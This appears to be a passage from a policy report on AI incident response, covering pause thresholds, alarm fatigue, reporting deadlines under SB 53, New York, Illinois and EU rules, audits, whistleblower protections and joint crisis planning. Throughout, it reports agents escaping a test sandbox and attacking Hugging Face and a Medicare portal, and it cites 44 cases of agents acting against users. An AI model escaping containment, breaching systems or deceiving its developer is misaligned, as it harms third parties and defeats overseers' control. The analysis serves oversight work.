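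A pause can also be short. If a one-day halt costs $2 million and would prevent the same $180 million loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above about 1%. It is therefore sensible to respond to most alarms by stopping briefly to investigate, then pausing for longer if the concern remains. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts works roughly like this.

Nobody knows precisely how much harm ignoring a real warning would cause, or how far a false one would set the work back, so after an alarm people can easily choose estimates that justify carrying on. They have a reason to do so, because the delay would certainly affect them while the harm is still hypothetical. A developer should therefore decide how it will respond before an alarm, including who can stop the work and what evidence would let it restart.

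OpenAI acted on such a threshold when Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026 it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A leading developer can evidently pause some of its work for a short time.

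### When people stop believing alarms

The usual objection to a low stopping point is that people learn to ignore alarms that are often false. A developer that watches 14 signs, each with a 10% chance of appearing in a month when nothing is wrong, can expect about 17 false alarms a year. If each one halts a major project, staff will soon look for reasons to dismiss the next. Mengesha likewise warns that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

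If staff start to ignore half of the alarms in the example above, they will act in only 17 or 18 of the 50 months of failure. A less sensitive alarm, which goes off in half of the failed months and only 2% of the sound ones, would catch 25 if staff acted on it every time. It would also give 19 false alarms instead of 95. An alarm that misses more failures can therefore prevent more harm if people trust it.

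This is a good argument against halting everything at the first anomaly, but a weaker one against checking. A developer can use sensitive alarms to start a quick investigation and save long pauses for stronger evidence. It also has to accept that some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. If managers criticise staff for these, staff will pause work less often than they should.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

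A developer's response does little to help people outside the company unless somebody tells them about it. Three American states have set deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident" to the state.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Illinois has a similar 72-hour rule (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

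The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, turns this into fixed periods:

| Type of incident | Deadline for a first report under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, such as to health or property | 15 days |

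These deadlines would not have sped up OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, since it told the public a day after linking its own agents to it. They might have sped up disclosure of the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI disclosed at least 29 days after documenting it. A 15-day rule would have cut that delay by two weeks, and a 72-hour rule by almost four weeks.

But a report to California would not necessarily have reached Australia. The state may pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the US government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. It also does not require the developer to notify the owner of a system its model entered, even though the owner can often do the most with an early warning.

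### Whether internal models count

Neither of those incidents clearly qualified for a report in the first place. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
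- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

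KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exemption for safety evaluations. The exemption is narrower than that suggests. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking skill in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. They think the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate before it knows whether these conditions apply, even though a report is meant to start that investigation.

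California's law applies to models that a company uses only internally. The reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The attack fell outside the reporting rule because of the type and amount of harm, not because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

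Constantin explains that the EU AI Act's reporting duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so the duty might have covered its part in the attack. But it would make little sense for a regulator to receive a report about only that part, which involved one twentieth of the agents.

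OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident, as quoted by The Next Web, includes "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would probably cover the incidents at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It might not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service in June, which was the more useful warning because it came before anyone else was harmed.

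Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of whatever would most change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. A regulator that requires more reports will also receive more false alarms, and needs staff who can tell which reports matter. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and letting companies combine or anonymise reports. They also want the state to have investigative powers, because the present laws require little more than a date and a short description.

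The public will learn little from the current system. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 and will be anonymous and aggregated (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). If that report lists no incidents, it will not mean the year was free of safety failures, since even the Hugging Face attack would not have counted.

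A state with a narrow reporting law can still sue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but this one began four months after the attack.

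### Audits and protection for staff

Large frontier developers in Illinois will need a yearly independent audit from January 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and explain each deviation. According to Levi and colleagues, the company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

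An Illinois auditor would notice if a company promised to monitor its agents and then didn't, but could still pass a company whose framework overlooks the main danger. The developer also hires its own auditor, just as bond issuers hire the agencies that rate them. Publishing the audits should help, because other experts can then criticise a lenient one, unless the redactions hide too much. New York's final law has neither an audit requirement nor whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

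Employees may know about a problem long before an auditor does. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a serious danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

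These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Luskin (2025) also criticised the protections, but called the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights a step forward. The title's "illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation.

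A warning about conduct that breaks no law is harder to protect. For SB 53 to protect them, the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring in 2026 would have needed a job the law covers and reasonable grounds to believe there was a specific danger of catastrophe. An engineer who sees only that nobody is watching a test may not have such grounds yet. The law's list of protected recipients also does not include journalists, who made the two employees' warning public.

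### What aviation does with near misses and crashes

Aviation makes it easier to report something that might turn out to be nothing. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, in which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe near misses and mistakes. NASA cannot punish anyone in aviation, so people have less to fear from reporting honestly, and it removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

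Because the reports are voluntary, they can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. Pilots could not have reported the central problem with the 737 MAX before the first crash, because Boeing had not told them about MCAS. A confidential reporting system for AI would likewise miss anything the agents did that staff never saw. It would also be harder to keep confidential. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but if an employee described a particular kind of escape from a test, people in the industry could probably guess the company.

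When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is independent of the FAA, can demand evidence, and decides for itself what to examine, including the FAA's conduct. It recommends changes but does not write the rules or impose fines. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's permission and worked within agreed limits.

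METR says outside researchers conducting a fuller AI investigation should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects the fuller investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

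In May 2026, METR's survey of agents inside four leading developers documented 44 incidents in which the agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A public body could not investigate all of these in depth, and aviation authorities don't try to do so with every near miss. It could investigate the worst few and look for patterns in the rest.

### Planning a joint response

Reports and investigations do not settle what everyone should do in the first hours of a serious failure. Mengesha argues that frontier safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect this question. The policies specify when a developer will restrict its own model, but not how the developer will work with rivals, cloud providers, hospitals or governments if prevention fails. As a result, these organisations might not seriously discuss how to work together until the crisis is under way.

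Other fields have settled some of this beforehand. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within a set time, even while the facts are uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue over definitions during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners of power, water and other critical systems.

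Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for AI, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans. It might find, for example, that a hospital expects to switch to a second AI supplier in an emergency when that supplier also plans to shut down.

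The plans would have to explain how each organisation turns a signal into a decision, because others can't predict its response from a threshold alone. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies disagree about where their own danger point is, so they may behave similarly, although a laboratory game is weak evidence of how large companies would respond to a real emergency.

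Nobody has tried the registry, and companies could file impressive plans they never intend to carry out. Mengesha would require them to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. This requirement would be hard to enforce when the facts are disputed, as they were over Claude Fable 5. Companies also have reasons to stay vague, since a precise promise limits what they can do under competitive pressure. A detailed plan could also help an attacker, so some of it would have to stay confidential.

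In September 2026, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact among developers would leave out the hospitals, cloud providers and government agencies that Mengesha wants to include.

They could start with drills, which need neither a registry nor a new law. A developer could send a government a practice warning in the middle of the night and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act. A drill like that would have exposed the slow inbox in Australia before OpenAI's real message arrived.
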